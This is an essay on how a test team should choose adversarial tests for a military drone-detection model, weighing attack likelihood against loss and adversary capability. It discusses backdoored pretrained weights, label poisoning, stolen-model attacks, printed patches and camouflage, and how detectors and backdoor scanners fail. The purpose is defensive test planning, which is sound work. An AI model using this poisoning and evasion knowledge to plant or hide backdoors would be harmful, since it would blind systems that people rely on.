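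Secrecy and patience could explain the absence of any attack, even one that no enemy has ever considered, so they cannot show that a particular attack is coming. A team that wants to test an attack with no record of use needs another reason, such as a successful field experiment or the size of the possible loss. It should also record the probability it assumed and the evidence for it, because a rating of "low" in a risk table doesn't distinguish "no known use against three deployed systems" from "no use in 20 years of war".

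## What would each rule choose to test on the same system?

Suppose the Air Force is about to field the drone detector. The test team knows of six attacks and has time to test three. All the numbers are invented. The chance is the probability that the enemy tries the attack during a war and it works. The loss is the harm a successful attack would do, on a scale where the worst of the six scores 100. Their product, the likelihood-consequence score, is the expected loss.

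| Attack | Chance | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys | 0.60 | 30 | 18.0 |
| Camouflage | 0.70 | 25 | 17.5 |
| Printed patch | 0.10 | 40 | 4.0 |
| Attack designed from a stolen model | 0.05 | 70 | 3.5 |
| Poisoned labels | 0.03 | 90 | 2.7 |
| Backdoored pretrained weights | 0.02 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Total | | | 47.7 |

Backdoored weights, meaning altered parameters in the model that the engineers download, score highest for loss because they could blind every drone in the fleet when the enemy chooses. By comparison, a net hides one truck, and a wooden decoy truck wastes one strike.

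The war in Ukraine gives some support to this ranking of the chances. Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* describes Russian vehicles painted in bold patterns that could hide them from Ukrainian drones. Miller's *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports on mannequins. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* (December 2026) describes dummy weapons left in plain view near real equipment that was much better hidden.

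Backdoors are at the other end of the scale. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers in the wild. Their report sums up a research program on backdoors run by IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. The technique itself looks workable, since *DETOUR* (2026) presents a backdoor for object detectors with a printable trigger that works at different positions and sizes. The 2 percent therefore mostly reflects doubt about whether the enemy could get an altered file to the engineers.

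### Three tests, three results

When a test exposes a weakness, the engineers fix it, which cuts the loss from that attack by 80 percent. A decoy attack that would have caused a 30-point loss then causes a 6-point loss.

A team using likelihood-consequence scoring chooses the three attacks with the highest expected losses, which are decoys, camouflage and the printed patch. Together they account for 39.5 of the detector's 47.7 points of expected loss. Fixing these weaknesses removes 80 percent of the 39.5 points, or 31.6, and leaves the detector with an expected loss of 16.1.

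Under the capabilities-based rule, all six attacks are feasible for a state adversary with engineers, spies and money. The team ranks them by loss and tests the top three, which are the attacks on the weights, the attacks on the labels and the stolen-model attack. Together these account for only 8.2 points of expected loss, so the fixes remove less than 7.

| Tests chosen | Expected loss left | Worst single loss left |
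|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 100 |
| Decoys, camouflage, patch (likelihood-consequence scoring) | 16.1 | 100 |
| Weights, labels, stolen model (state's feasible set, ranked by loss) | 41.1 | 40 |
| Decoys, camouflage, weights (a mixture) | 17.7 | 90 |

Each rule does best on the measure it was designed to improve. Scoring by likelihood minimizes expected loss when all tests cost the same and all fixes work equally well. Ranking by loss minimizes the worst case, as the maximin rule does. The table therefore shows how much each rule gives up on the other's measure, but not which rule is better. *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026) similarly argues, about engineering in general, that different interpretations of likelihood and consequence produce different measures, and that no single measure reveals every vulnerability.

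Lowering the worst possible loss raises the expected loss, but not at a steady rate. Replacing the patch test with a test of the weights adds 1.6 points of expected loss and lowers the worst loss only from 100 to 90, because the poisoned labels are still there. To lower the worst loss to 70, the team must also test the labels and drop the camouflage test, which raises the expected loss to 29.5. To lower the worst loss to 40, it must drop the decoy test too, which adds another 11.6 points to the expected loss. Measured by worst loss, a team that reserves one test in three for catastrophic attacks gains little protection.

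### How wrong can the chances be?

Likelihood-consequence scoring would still select decoys and camouflage for testing even if analysts had greatly overestimated the likelihood of either. Camouflage would stay in the top three unless its likelihood fell from 70 percent to below 14 percent, and decoys would stay unless theirs fell from 60 percent to below about 12 percent.

The third choice is much less secure. The patch scores 4.0, and the stolen-model attack would match it at a chance of

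4.0 / 70 ≈ 0.057.

If the chance is above 5.7 percent instead of 5 percent, the team should test the stolen-model attack and drop the patch, but no intelligence analyst can reliably tell those two figures apart.

Analysts may give the team a phrase instead of a figure. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which US intelligence agencies must follow, ties standard phrases to ranges of probability. "Almost no chance" covers 1 to 5 percent and "very unlikely" covers 5 to 20 percent, so the stolen-model attack sits on the border between them. Poisoned labels would outrank the patch above a probability of about 4.4 percent, and backdoored weights would do so above 4 percent. Both thresholds fall within "almost no chance", so an analyst could correctly use that phrase for a backdoor and the team would still not know whether to test for it. The patch's own score is also uncertain, because "very unlikely"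 could put it anywhere from 2 to 8.

The 5 percent also combines several separate guesses. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the enemy recovers a drone with the model intact, a 40 percent chance that its engineers can then extract the model, and a 25 percent chance that they turn it into an attack that works in the field. The product is 5 percent. If the chance of extraction is slightly higher, at 50 percent, the product is 6.25 percent and the third test changes.

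Recovering the hardware, at least, is realistic. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that Ukraine's military intelligence service published details of the computer that lets Russia's V2U drone find its own targets. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* describes another recovered Russian drone that carried only a camera and a computer. An adversary would presumably examine an American detector on a crashed drone in the same way.

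Choosing wrongly does little harm when two attacks score almost the same. If the chance of the stolen-model attack really is 5 percent and the team tests it instead of the patch, the expected loss rises only from 16.1 to 16.5. But if the true chance were 20 percent, the attack would score 14, and testing the patch instead would raise the expected loss by 8 points.

The weights, labels and stolen-model tests would leave less expected loss than the decoy, camouflage and patch tests only if analysts had underestimated the chances of all three rare attacks nearly fivefold. The true chances would then be about 24 percent for the stolen model, 14 percent for the labels and 10 percent for the weights.

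### Whose attacks are feasible?

In this example, the capabilities-based rule requires the tester to specify an adversary but not to estimate its intent. Changing the adversary changes the tests, even though the detector and the losses stay the same.

| Adversary | Feasible set | Tests chosen by loss | Expected loss left from all six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field unit | Camouflage, decoys, patch | Patch, decoys, camouflage | 16.1 |
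| Field unit that can send a captured drone to a laboratory | The same, plus the stolen-model attack | Stolen model, patch, decoys | 27.3 |
| State | All six | Weights, labels, stolen model | 41.1 |

Against a field unit, the capabilities-based rule leads to the same tests as likelihood-consequence scoring. The unit can paint trucks, build dummies and put up a printed sheet that someone else designed, but it cannot bribe a labeler in another country. The team has time for three tests, so it can test all three feasible attacks without ranking them.

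Setting the boundary of the feasible set is therefore a judgment about the threat. A planner who chooses "state" over "field unit" has judged who the enemy is and what help it will have, and that choice changes the expected loss by 25 points. Owners who use Shapira and colleagues' FRAME software make the same kind of judgment when they choose an attacker.

This judgment is usually easier than the one likelihood scoring requires, which can depend on telling 5 percent from 5.7 percent. An analyst can often find out whether an army has machine-learning engineers or an intelligence service that recruits foreign contractors. But a mistake about the boundary is harder to notice. If the adversary really is an isolated field unit, the worst loss left after the three tests is 8 points, from the patch. If a state is helping the unit, the worst loss is 100 points, from an attack that was never on the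 team's list.

The middle row shows a different weakness, which comes from ranking attacks by loss alone. Once the enemy becomes capable of studying a captured drone in a laboratory, the stolen-model attack enters the test set and replaces camouflage, the most likely of the six attacks. A team that also looked for variety might notice that the patch and stolen-model attacks can both end in a printed pattern, and test camouflage in place of one of them.

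### When one test covers two attacks

The table treats every attack as a separate problem with its own fix. This matters because, as Cox (2009) shows in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, working down a priority list until the money runs out does not produce the greatest reduction in risk when the benefits of different measures are correlated. He recommends choosing the whole set of measures together, as an investor would choose a portfolio.

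Poisoned labels and backdoored weights, for example, both leave a hidden trigger in the finished detector if the enemy uses the labels to plant a backdoor. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes that a backdoor in a pretrained model can persist after engineers train the model further on their own data. The TrojAI researchers concentrated on scanning finished models, partly because buyers often can't see the training data. A single scan might therefore catch a backdoor from either source.

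If the scan removed 80 percent of the losses from both the labels and the weights, it would be worth more than the patch test, since the two together account for 4.7 points of expected loss. Decoys, camouflage and the scan would leave an expected loss of 15.5 and a worst loss of 70, both lower than for the top three from the likelihood ranking. The capabilities-based team could then use its spare test on the patch, which would lower its expected loss from 41.1 to 37.9 and its worst loss from 40 to 30.

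Tests also differ in the time and resources they need, which the example ignores. Flying over netting and wooden trucks takes aircraft, crews and good weather. In one TrojAI contest, Reese and colleagues gave teams ten minutes to scan each object detector. Several existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours, while a new one, ODSCAN, needed a few hundred seconds. A team with a scanner that fast would not have to give up a flight test to use it. Adding the scan to the tests of decoys, camouflage and the patch would leave an expected loss of 12.3 and a worst loss of 70. With the older scanners, the choice would be less obvious, especially if the team had to check a new version of the detector every few months.

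### What an 80 percent fix means

In trials on 594 object detectors, about half of them with backdoors, ODSCAN was right 94 percent of the time, while scanners adapted from simpler image models were right 61 percent of the time. But *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that ODSCAN fails when a backdoor does not link a particular class of object to a particular wrong answer. A trigger that made a detector miss vehicles of every kind might be such a case. The 80 percent figure is therefore plausible for the kinds of backdoor that researchers have worked with, but doubtful for others.

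Finding a backdoor is also easier than removing it. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because a repaired model may keep some of the hidden behavior. In one of their trials on image classifiers, the triggers still worked about 24 percent of the time after simple pruning and 7 percent of the time after the best method tested. The repairs therefore stopped the triggers about 76 and 93 percent of the time, which is close to or above the assumed 80 percent, but these models only label whole images. The engineers working on the drone detector could avoid the problem by discarding the downloaded model and starting again from another, if they had time to repeat the training.

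The assumption matters most for the column of worst losses. The table treats an 80 percent fix as meaning that the attack always does a fifth of the damage. It could also mean that the team has an 80 percent chance of eliminating the attack and otherwise misses it altogether. The expected loss is the same either way, but under the second meaning backdoored weights can still cause the full 100-point loss after the test. The chance of that falls from 2 percent to 0.4 percent.

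Backdoors are closer to the second case, because a scan either finds the trigger or doesn't, so the fall from 100 to 40 is the least reliable result in the table. The chance of any loss of 70 points or more is a fairer measure of what the capabilities-based tests achieve. If the attacks are independent and each fix works four times in five, the three tests cut that chance from about 10 percent to about 2 percent, while the likelihood-based tests leave it at about 10 percent.

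### An enemy that responds

So far, all the chances have stayed fixed while the Air Force improved its detector. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that holding them fixed is a serious mistake when attackers can study their options before they act.

In one of their examples, a terrorist can choose between attack A, which has a 30 percent chance of success, and attack B, which has a 60 percent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which would save 900,000 of those lives if the terrorist chose that attack. Or the defender can protect lightly against both, which would save 800,000 whichever attack the terrorist chose. B looks better for the terrorist, so a defender who relies on these figures protects only against B.

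Now suppose the terrorist can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60 percent chance that it will, and he uses it. Otherwise he switches to A, which succeeds 30 percent of the time. Protecting only against B saves an expected

0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives,

while protecting lightly against both saves

(0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000.

The defender's original estimates were correct, but he failed to allow for what the terrorist would learn. An enemy with a stolen copy of the drone detector can also learn, by trying out patterns on it.

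Records of past attacks can mislead in a similar way. Brown and Cox invent a history in which attack A succeeded 46 percent of the time and attack B 11 percent, because the attackers sent their best people on A and their weakest on B. Elite attackers succeeded 50 percent of the time with A and 91 percent with B, and ordinary ones 5 percent with A and 10 percent with B. A defender who relied on the overall rates would strengthen the defenses against A, and if that drove all the attackers to B, their success rate would roughly double. If an army's best engineers have worked on camouflage while nobody competent has tried poisoning, the record will make poisoning look harder than it is.

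Brown and Cox recommend considering a range of probabilities and choosing the defense whose largest expected loss across that range is smallest. For the drone detector, the team could use the top of each range in the intelligence standards. If analysts call both the patch and the stolen-model attack "very unlikely", the patch scores 8 and the stolen-model attack scores 14 at 20 percent, so the third test should be the stolen-model attack. If they call the stolen-model attack "almost no chance", it scores at most 3.5, at 5 percent, and the patch remains the third test. The team doesn't need an exact probability, but the analysts' choice of phrase can still determine which attack it tests.

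Ranking attacks by loss is not necessarily the better rule when the enemy responds to fixes. Suppose the Air Force fixes the system's weaknesses to decoys, camouflage and the patch, and the enemy turns to the three attacks that the team left out. The chances of those attacks would have to rise about fourfold before the expected loss reached 41.1 points, the loss that remains after the capabilities-based tests even if the enemy doesn't respond. The enemy could also respond to the capabilities-based tests, by building more decoys.

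*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) uses a mathematical model to show that the best policy against chance dangers is to concentrate resources where they have the most impact, while the best policy against a strategic opponent is to spread them to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Choosing three all-or-nothing tests makes it hard to spread effort well. If the team could divide its time freely, and half a test brought half the benefit, it could hold every loss to about 28 points. It would spend most of its time on the weights, labels and stolen model, two-fifths of a test on the patch and a little on decoys. The expected loss would be 39.7, so this plan beats the capabilities-based choice of three full tests on both measures.

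The enemy can also switch to some attacks faster than others. A crew can repaint a truck overnight, but the enemy can't insert a backdoor until the engineers download a new model or retrain the old one. The quickest response to a successful camouflage test is therefore probably camouflage in a pattern that the test did not include. The experts in Chapple's article expect any vivid pattern to work only briefly, and a fix that the engineers trained on last month's patterns may not last much longer.

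## Does the lesson of force planning carry over to choosing tests?

Planners who prepare for the wrong enemy often still end up with a useful force. In 1991, for example, the US Army fought Iraq with equipment meant for repelling a Soviet invasion. Tanks, fuel trucks and trained crews are useful against many armies, but a defense against one attack on a drone detector may be much less useful against other attacks.

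### Does a fix for one attack stop others?

The evidence is mostly discouraging. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared defenses for software that detects people in images, testing them against small printed patches and patterned clothing that covers most of the body. For a truck, the rough equivalents would be a printed sheet on the roof and patterned netting over the whole vehicle. The scores below are average precision, out of 100, when the attacker knew about the defense.

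| Defense | Against a patch | Against two clothing patterns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 and 0.3 |
| Jedi, which masks suspected patches | 64.4 | 2.3 and 0.7 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 and 56.4 |

Jedi helped a lot against patches but hardly at all against clothing. PBCAT, the researchers' own method, trains the detector on images with small, strong patches and faint noise over the whole picture. It also protected against patterned clothing, which did not appear in training, so a defense can carry over to a new attack. How well it carries over depends on the model. A detector of a different design, trained the same way, scored 56.8 against one clothing pattern and only 16.8 against the other.

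Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, found that training a malware detector against one of two attacks gave no useful protection against the other. In the white-box attack, the adversary alters the numbers the model receives. In the black-box attack, the adversary rewrites the malicious program without breaking it. Against the undefended model, the white-box attack always succeeded and the black-box attack succeeded 13 percent of the time. Training against the black-box attack cut its success rate to 5 percent but left the white-box attack's at 100 percent. Training against the white-box attack did little to stop the black-box one. The researchers call robustness a property of the "model-threat pairing".

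They also varied the strength of the white-box attack. After training against a weak version, the best model stopped nearly all weak attacks, but an attack allowed to make changes four times as large still succeeded 76 percent of the time. Training against the strong version also protected against the weak one, though the model then caught only 58 percent of ordinary malware, down from 70 percent. A bounding threat can therefore work for different strengths of one attack, but not for different kinds of attack.

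Training a model against one attack can make it more vulnerable to another. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, studied 21 ways of altering a picture, from tiny pixel changes to artificial fog. They took a model that already resisted one pixel attack, trained it briefly against each kind of alteration, and measured how well it then resisted the others. Training against pixel attacks usually helped against changes such as fog, but training against those changes usually weakened the model against pixel attacks. Across all the pairs they measured, the losses slightly outweighed the gains.

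Different types of defense can interfere with each other too. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) tested about 700 combinations of defenses on a small image classifier. Adversarial training (training a model on attacked examples) conflicted with a method for removing backdoors from the finished model, but worked well with cleaning the training data beforehand. If these results hold for larger models, engineers who harden the drone detector against printed patterns could undo part of an earlier backdoor repair.

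Hardening may also help an enemy who captures the model. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) found that attacks designed on adversarially trained models work better against other models than attacks designed on ordinary ones. An army that recovered a hardened detector from a crashed drone might therefore be better able to design attacks on the Air Force's other detectors.

Force planners can expect some benefit from a purchase even when they misjudge the enemy. A test team can't count on a fix helping if it guesses the wrong attack, so a wrong guess does more harm under either planning rule. A detector fixed against only the most likely attack may still be open to the next one, and fixing it against only rare attacks may not help with ordinary netting. Under either rule, the team needs to test several dissimilar attacks and repeat some old tests after every fix.

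### How quickly can engineers repair a mistake?

A navy that orders the wrong ship may have to use it for 30 years. The 2001 Review justified its new approach by uncertainty about threats decades away, whereas the Air Force retrains the drone detector every few months. Li, Akil and Bertino found that a monthly update took about 14 minutes on one graphics card without any defense, about an hour with most defenses, and 18 hours with the slowest. If repairs were always this quick, the Air Force could wait to see what the enemy did before responding.

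Computing is only part of the delay. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a firm whose evaluators produced findings every two weeks, while its engineers changed the working product only three times in five months. This suggests that findings came faster than the engineers could act on them, although a policy of saving up changes for a few large releases would produce the same pattern. To update the detector, someone would also have to film the new camouflage, label the footage, check the retrained model and load it onto the drones.

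Corrupted data can take much longer to repair, because retraining on the same data puts the backdoor back. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) planted a backdoor in a language model that classifies short texts. They poisoned 67 of its 67,349 training records, and the trigger worked 98 percent of the time, while accuracy on normal text stayed within a point of an unpoisoned model's. The same proportion of a 40,000-frame training set would be 40 frames, though an image detector might need more or fewer. To be safe, the contractor might have to relabel every frame, which would take one person about 17 weeks at a minute per frame. A larger staff could finish sooner, but the work would not start until somebody suspected the labels.

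Pentagon headquarters staff who design future forces can consider many possible missions, while regional commanders have to be ready to carry out particular war plans with the forces they already have. Uncertainty about the enemy therefore matters more at headquarters. For the detector, this suggests that tests at the design stage should cover what attackers could do, and tests just before deployment should focus on what they are likely to do.

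During design, engineers are still choosing a pretrained model, a labeling contractor and a way to protect the files on the drone, and nobody knows where the drone will fly. Shortly before deployment, the Air Force knows the region and the likely opponent, so the team can buy or copy the opponent's netting.

But some tests for unlikely attacks have to come late. The compressed model that runs on the drone doesn't exist until the end of development, so the team can't scan it for backdoors before then. Each round of retraining also gives an adversary another chance to corrupt the data. Even a field commander with a current war plan prepares for the enemy's most dangerous course of action as well as its most likely one.

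Repair time, including the time to notice the attack, is a better guide than the stage of development. Suppose the Air Force could manage without the detector for two weeks. If noticing a new camouflage pattern and retraining against it takes ten days, the team can put off testing that pattern until intelligence shows that the enemy is using it. But if it takes three months to find and replace corrupted labels, the team should look for them in advance, even if the attack seems unlikely.

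### What is a test worth?

An extra tank battalion can fight even if nobody has measured how well, but a test of the detector provides only information, which has value only if it could change what somebody does. *Reliability of AI Agents* makes this point about companies, which benefit from an evaluation only through a repair that depends on its result. The military could also respond to a test of its detector by restricting where the drone flies or having an analyst watch all of its video.

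A simple formula shows when a test is worth running. Let *q* be the chance that the detector has a certain weakness, *d* the chance that the test finds it if it exists, *K* the cost of repair and *C* the cost of the test. *B* is the expected loss that a repair would prevent if the weakness is real. Assume that the test gives no false alarms and that *B* is larger than *K*. The value of the test is

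*V* = *qd*(*B* − *K*) − *C* − max(0, *qB* − *K*).

The last term is what the Air Force could gain without the test, either by repairing the detector anyway or by doing nothing.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a printed patch would cause 40 points of loss if it worked, the enemy has a 20 percent chance of trying it, and a repair would remove 80 percent of the loss. Then *B* is 0.2 × 0.8 × 40 = 6.4. Suppose also that the repair carries a penalty of 3 points, including delay and lost accuracy, and that the test carries a penalty of half a point and finds a real weakness 90 percent of the time.

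| Chance that the detector is vulnerable | Gain from testing first | Best gain without a test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.35 | 0 (do nothing) | −0.35 |
| 50% | 1.03 | 0.20 (repair anyway) | 0.83 |
| 95% | 2.41 | 3.08 (repair anyway) | −0.67 |

The test is worth running only when the team is unsure of the result. If engineers are already almost certain that a patch or a net defeats the detector, they should fix the detector and use the first flight to find out something else. They can fly over the net later to check the repair. A likelihood-consequence score would instead put the 95 percent case first, because the patch is most likely to work there.

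The formula can also favor a test for an unlikely attack. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the downloaded model contains a backdoor, and that an enemy who planted one would certainly use it, at a loss of 100 points. With the other figures unchanged, *B* is 80 and the test is worth

0.02 × 0.9 × (80 − 3) − 0.5 ≈ 0.89,

slightly more than the patch test at its best in the table. The expected loss from the backdoor is 2 points, compared with 4 from the patch, so ranking by expected loss would put them the other way round. If the engineers had to start again from another pretrained model at a cost of 10 points, the backdoor test would still be worth 0.76.

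This result depends heavily on the 90 percent chance of finding the backdoor. Suppose the team runs 300 ordinary trials and sees no failures. If the detector failed in one trial out of 100, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the team has good evidence against a failure that common. If it failed in one trial out of 10,000, the chance would be 97 percent, and the team would have almost no evidence against the failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight sets of AI safety tests and likewise found them adequate for common failures but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

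Ordinary flights would almost never include a backdoor's trigger, so the team needs a scanner or another targeted search. Kaur shows that the value of such a search depends on how well it separates safe models from unsafe ones. A scanner that raised an alarm for every model would catch every backdoor but wouldn't help the engineers decide which models to reject.

### Testing by point of access

Davis reduced a long list of possible wars to a few missions they had in common. A test team can similarly group attacks by where the adversary gets in, rather than start with a catalog of named techniques. It asks what would happen if an adversary controlled some of the training data, the pretrained model, the scene in front of the camera, or the computer on the drone.

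*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) proposes a procedure along these lines. Testers first write down what the system must achieve, then list the ways an adversary could influence the model's behavior, decide what would count as failure, and run scenarios. An attack succeeds if a feasible action by the adversary makes the system fail at its task, even if nobody has broken into a computer. A team using that standard would have to consider a truck crew with patterned netting, which a narrow cyber test could miss.

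To test the training data, the team could slip a known number of poisoned frames into a copy of the data set, then see whether the contractor's checks catch them and how the trained model behaves if the checks miss any. It should try several amounts, because testing only one could make a defense look much better or worse than it is. When Waheed and colleagues trained their language model with a method designed to protect privacy, 67 poisoned records produced a backdoor that worked less than 4 percent of the time, while 3,367 produced one that worked at least 97 percent of the time.

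The main weakness of this approach is that very different attacks can use the same point of access. A roof patch and a net both work through the camera, and the *PBCAT* results show that a defense may stop one and miss the other. The team therefore needs to test at least two dissimilar attacks for each important access point. It still has to judge whether the adversary could get that access.

### A mixed rule

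These differences between forces and tests support using capability and likelihood for separate decisions. This rule is an extrapolation, since nobody appears to have tried it on a military detector.

The team first uses the adversary's capabilities to decide which attacks to list. It describes the adversary, works out which access points it could reach, and lists feasible attacks through each one, whether or not anyone expects them. The team then decides the order and depth of the tests based on how likely each attack is. If the drone is going to a region where the opposing army uses netting and decoys, the team tests those first, in different light and weather and from different heights. A less likely attack might get a single trial. The team should lower the priority of any test whose result would not change a decision.

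The team reserves part of its budget for attacks that are unlikely but could do severe damage, especially damage that would take a long time to repair. With 20 test days, it might reserve four. It should use them on tests that each cover several attacks, as the backdoor scan did in the earlier six-attack example.

Finally, the team writes down in advance which events will make it revise the list. These could include the loss of a drone in enemy territory, a new theater, a change of pretrained model or labeling contractor, or a field experiment in which an attack that had worked only in simulation fools a real camera. A completed repair should also prompt a revision, because it may have weakened another defense. Unless these events are written down, a team under pressure to deploy can always put off the revision.

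### Objections to the mixed rule

Critics can object that a list based on capability never ends. Davis could keep his list short because he expected the armed services to fill most of the gaps unprompted, but a test team can't expect a defense built for one attack to cover others. Grouping attacks by the access they require gives a better answer, because an adversary can interfere with a detector in only so many places, though each place still allows endless variations. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026), which concerns tests of AI agents, argues that no finite set of tests can cover every plausible attack, and that the results are evidence only about the search the testers made. The team should therefore report, for example, that it found no successful patch in two days of searching with a given method, rather than certify the detector as safe from patches.

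The size of the reserve is also partly arbitrary. No formula gives four days out of 20, but reserving no time for unlikely attacks is a choice too. The team can at least set a sensible minimum, which is enough time for a test with a real chance of finding the weakness. Half a day of ordinary flights would reveal almost nothing about a backdoor, so the team should either set aside enough time for a proper scan or admit that it has not tested for backdoors.

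Experience can then adjust the share. Wang and colleagues faced a related problem in deciding which attack to train against next. Their method gives each attack a bonus of

√(2 ln *N* / *n*),

where *N* is the total number of training rounds so far and *n* is the number that used this attack. After 100 rounds, an attack used 50 times gets a bonus of 0.43, and one used twice gets 2.15. The bonus makes the method return to neglected attacks without ignoring what has worked. A test team could copy the idea, but it would also have to account for severity, because a rarely tested attack may be harmless.

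A more serious objection is that a mixture can hide the choice between the two rules. If the rule states no weights, as in the Pentagon's 2026 cyber testing manual, an official could approve almost any set of tests and call it balanced.

The remedy is to record the reason for each test. The team would justify six days of netting tests by writing that the opposing army uses netting, and one day of backdoor scanning by writing that a backdoor attack is unlikely but could disable the whole fleet. *The Illusion of Evaluation* recommends stating the planned decision, the assumed adversary, the test budget, the uncertainty the decision-maker will accept, and the attacks left out. The team could also add a second ranking that ignores likelihood, so that a reviewer could see which tests depend on a forecast of the enemy's behavior.

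Writing down the reasons doesn't remove the need for judgment, and it may not protect the reserve. Tests for rare attacks will usually find nothing, so a program manager who is short of time will be tempted to cut them first. An official outside the program should have to approve that cut, and the record should name the attacks that go untested as a result.
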